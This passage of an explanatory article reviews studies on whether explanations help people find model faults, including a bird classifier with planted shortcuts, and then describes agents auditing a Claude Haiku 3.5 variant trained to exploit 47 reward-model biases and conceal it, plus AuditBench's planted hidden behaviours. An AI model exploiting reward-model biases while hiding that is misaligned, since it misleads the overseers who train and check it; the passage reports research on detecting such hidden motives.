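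Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the unusual apartments. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that these apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. They also reanalyzed the first two experiments and found that the group with all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output, following its advice and estimating prices. They had not planned that analysis, so it is weaker evidence.

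The participants were members of the public recruited online, and they were correcting single predictions. An engineer looking for a fault may find a list of weights less distracting. But the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues also often missed problems in graphs, so professional experience alone isn't enough.

### A bird classifier left by an intern

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave practitioners a more realistic task. They first conducted 18 interviews to learn what people look for in a faulty image model, and designed an interface based on the answers. They then ran 18 one-hour sessions with people who had machine-learning experience, six of whom had built at most one image model. Each participant took over a classifier of ten bird species from an intern who had left, and had to decide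 whether a company could deploy it.

The researchers had planted faults by choosing the pictures. Every gila woodpecker in the training data appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did, so the classifier made mistakes on test pictures of gila woodpeckers without a cactus. Hooded mergansers appeared on water in both training and test pictures, so the classifier could identify them by the water and still be right. It had also learned that pine grosbeaks are red, which is true of the males but not of the yellow females.

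One page of the interface had a table showing which species the classifier confused. Clicking a cell showed its pictures with SmoothGrad heat maps. Crowd workers had labelled the highlighted areas with words such as "cactus", and the software counted how often each word went with a prediction. For example, if the classifier used a cactus in 20 of 100 pictures and classified 5 of those 20 correctly, participants would see scores of 20% and 25%. Other pages let them search for a feature or read how an expert would recognise each species.

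Participants received one point for identifying a fault and a suitable repair, and half a point for the fault alone. They averaged 3.5 faults with repairs, and the most successful found seven. Balayn and colleagues count about two-thirds of the participants as successful. Three very experienced participants found fewer than two faults, apparently because they did not approach the task by examining what the model had learned. The researchers left these three out of their plots. If they also left them out of the average, the average for all participants is below 3.5.

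Participants seldom considered that a correct prediction might depend on the wrong feature until the researchers prompted them. The sessions began with free exploration, and then the researchers raised four particular failures, so the scores include some prompted discoveries. The number of silent failures people found unprompted would better indicate how they would do alone.

Many participants began by looking at the wrong predictions in the table, which would not lead them directly to the mergansers. Some noticed such faults by accident because the interface showed correctly classified pictures beside the mistakes. Others saw "water" or "branch" in the word list for the whole dataset and realised that neither is part of a bird.

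Several habits led people to the wrong diagnosis or made them miss a fault:

- Some assumed that the features behind correct predictions must be relevant, and that the features behind wrong predictions must therefore be irrelevant.
- Some formed a theory from very few pictures and did not check it on others. One participant decided that the classifier relied too much on colour, found pictures of other species that seemed to agree, and stopped looking for more specific faults.
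- Some took a striking word in the list seriously although it applied to only a few pictures.
- People with little experience of image models dismissed some rare errors as not worth investigating. A rare error in a test may still be harmful, and the species or situation may be commoner in use.

Only two participants asked how the software made the heat maps, and none considered that some highlighted pixels might be noise. Some blamed the data for every fault and did not consider the network's design or training settings. The interface may have encouraged this by displaying so much data.

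This study had no comparison group without explanations either. Balayn and colleagues report that participants checked their theories more often than the people in the earlier interviews, most of whom did not check theirs. But the interviewees were discussing a hypothetical model they could not use, so the difference may have little to do with the explanations.

### AI agents as investigators

An AI agent can read far more explanations in an hour than a person can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted hidden motive. This version's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general text, included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during later training. One was a preference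 for recipes containing chocolate. Later training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting documented biases of reward models, not just notice the chocolate. The agent could talk to the model, and in different runs it could also search training data, examine sparse autoencoder features or read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. Anthropic gives the success rates for agents without access to training data. For the other settings, the table shows only how the tools compared.

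| Training data available to search | Neither tool | Sparse autoencoder | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% | Under 3% | 12–15% |
| All stages | Lower than with pretraining data alone | No reliable gain | Higher than without it |
| Pretraining only | High | No reliable gain | No gain |

Plain search worked well with only the pretraining data because agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Agents with data from every stage had the same documents but were less successful because they mostly searched the later stages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think these agents started with a strong expectation that the motive came from later training.

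The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but no clear feature for the idea of a reward-model bias. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, agents succeeded when the sparse autoencoder was trained on the faulty model's own data and failed when it was trained on data without the invented study. In this experiment, both tools were trained on general data that did not include the study.

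The comparison is still uneven, because the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the faulty model, which had been trained on text about the study. Its descriptions could therefore include information the copy had already learned, even if the activation did not contain it. Applying the autoencoder to activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to show where the information came from. If the descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases, the likely source would be what the copy had already learned.

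The result also depended on knowing which layer to examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed both tools just before the middle of the network, where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from a natural language autoencoder two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone investigating an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose, so 12–15% may be too high an estimate.

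Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports. Two of the paper's authors graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until the model's grades matched theirs. They also instructed the grader to accept evidence from inside the model under investigation, because an earlier version had given such evidence too little credit. This change seems reasonable, though it favours tools that read activations.

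Running an agent repeatedly could make up for a low success rate. If every run has an independent 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{10} \approx 75\%$$

If each run has a 3% chance of finding the root cause, the chance that at least one of ten runs finds it is only 26%. Even if one did, about nine of the ten reports would miss it, and somebody would have to work out which one was right. Runs of the same agent may also repeat the same mistake, as the agents that searched the wrong stage of the data did.

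*AuditBench* (2026) tested agents on a wider range of planted behaviours, with 56 models, 14 hidden behaviours and 13 combinations of tools. The most successful agents had tools that used a second model to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. These tools examine only the model's replies, not its activations. As with plain search, these agents did well without explanations.

### Expectations, comparisons and second methods

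A reader might be more likely to notice a fault after deciding what a sound model should do before looking at an explanation, but the evidence is indirect. In the third apartment experiment, everyone estimated the price before seeing the model. People who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than the equivalent groups had in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that estimating first may have helped people notice the unusual apartments, but they did not randomly assign who estimated first. The fourth experiment did use random assignment to test the effect of a note, but nobody can write such a note for a fault that is still unknown.

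The bird study offers weaker support. All but one participant used knowledge about birds, often to compare the features the classifier used with those it should have used. Two people worked out that body colour separates two kinds of woodpecker, but they did not read the expert page about pine grosbeaks and missed the difference between males and females. In a direct test, half the participants would write down the features they expected before anyone saw a heat map.

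Having a sound model for comparison should help readers avoid false alarms, since heat maps from normal models often highlighted the hospital tags in the 2022 tests too. But none of the three user studies tested whether people find more faults when they have a sound model to compare. Some participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues wanted to compare models, but the interface did not allow it.

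Comparing a faulty model with a sound one also has limits, even when a sound one is available. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, the method needs two closely related models, only one of which shows the unwanted behaviour, and the features whose activity differs most between them may not cause that behaviour.

The evidence for using a second method is better but mixed. Agents that could search all the training data found the root cause more often when they also had a natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as almost a distraction from searching. So a second tool can waste effort if the first already works well.

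The bird study gives an example of people using two kinds of explanation together. The list of words showed that the classifier associated red with pine grosbeaks. But only the picture and its heat map showed that it had mistaken one American goldfinch for a pine grosbeak because the photograph's brightness made part of the bird look red. Some participants who had drawn the wrong conclusion from a few heat maps said the word counts could have prevented it, but the researchers did not test this by giving some people only one kind of explanation.
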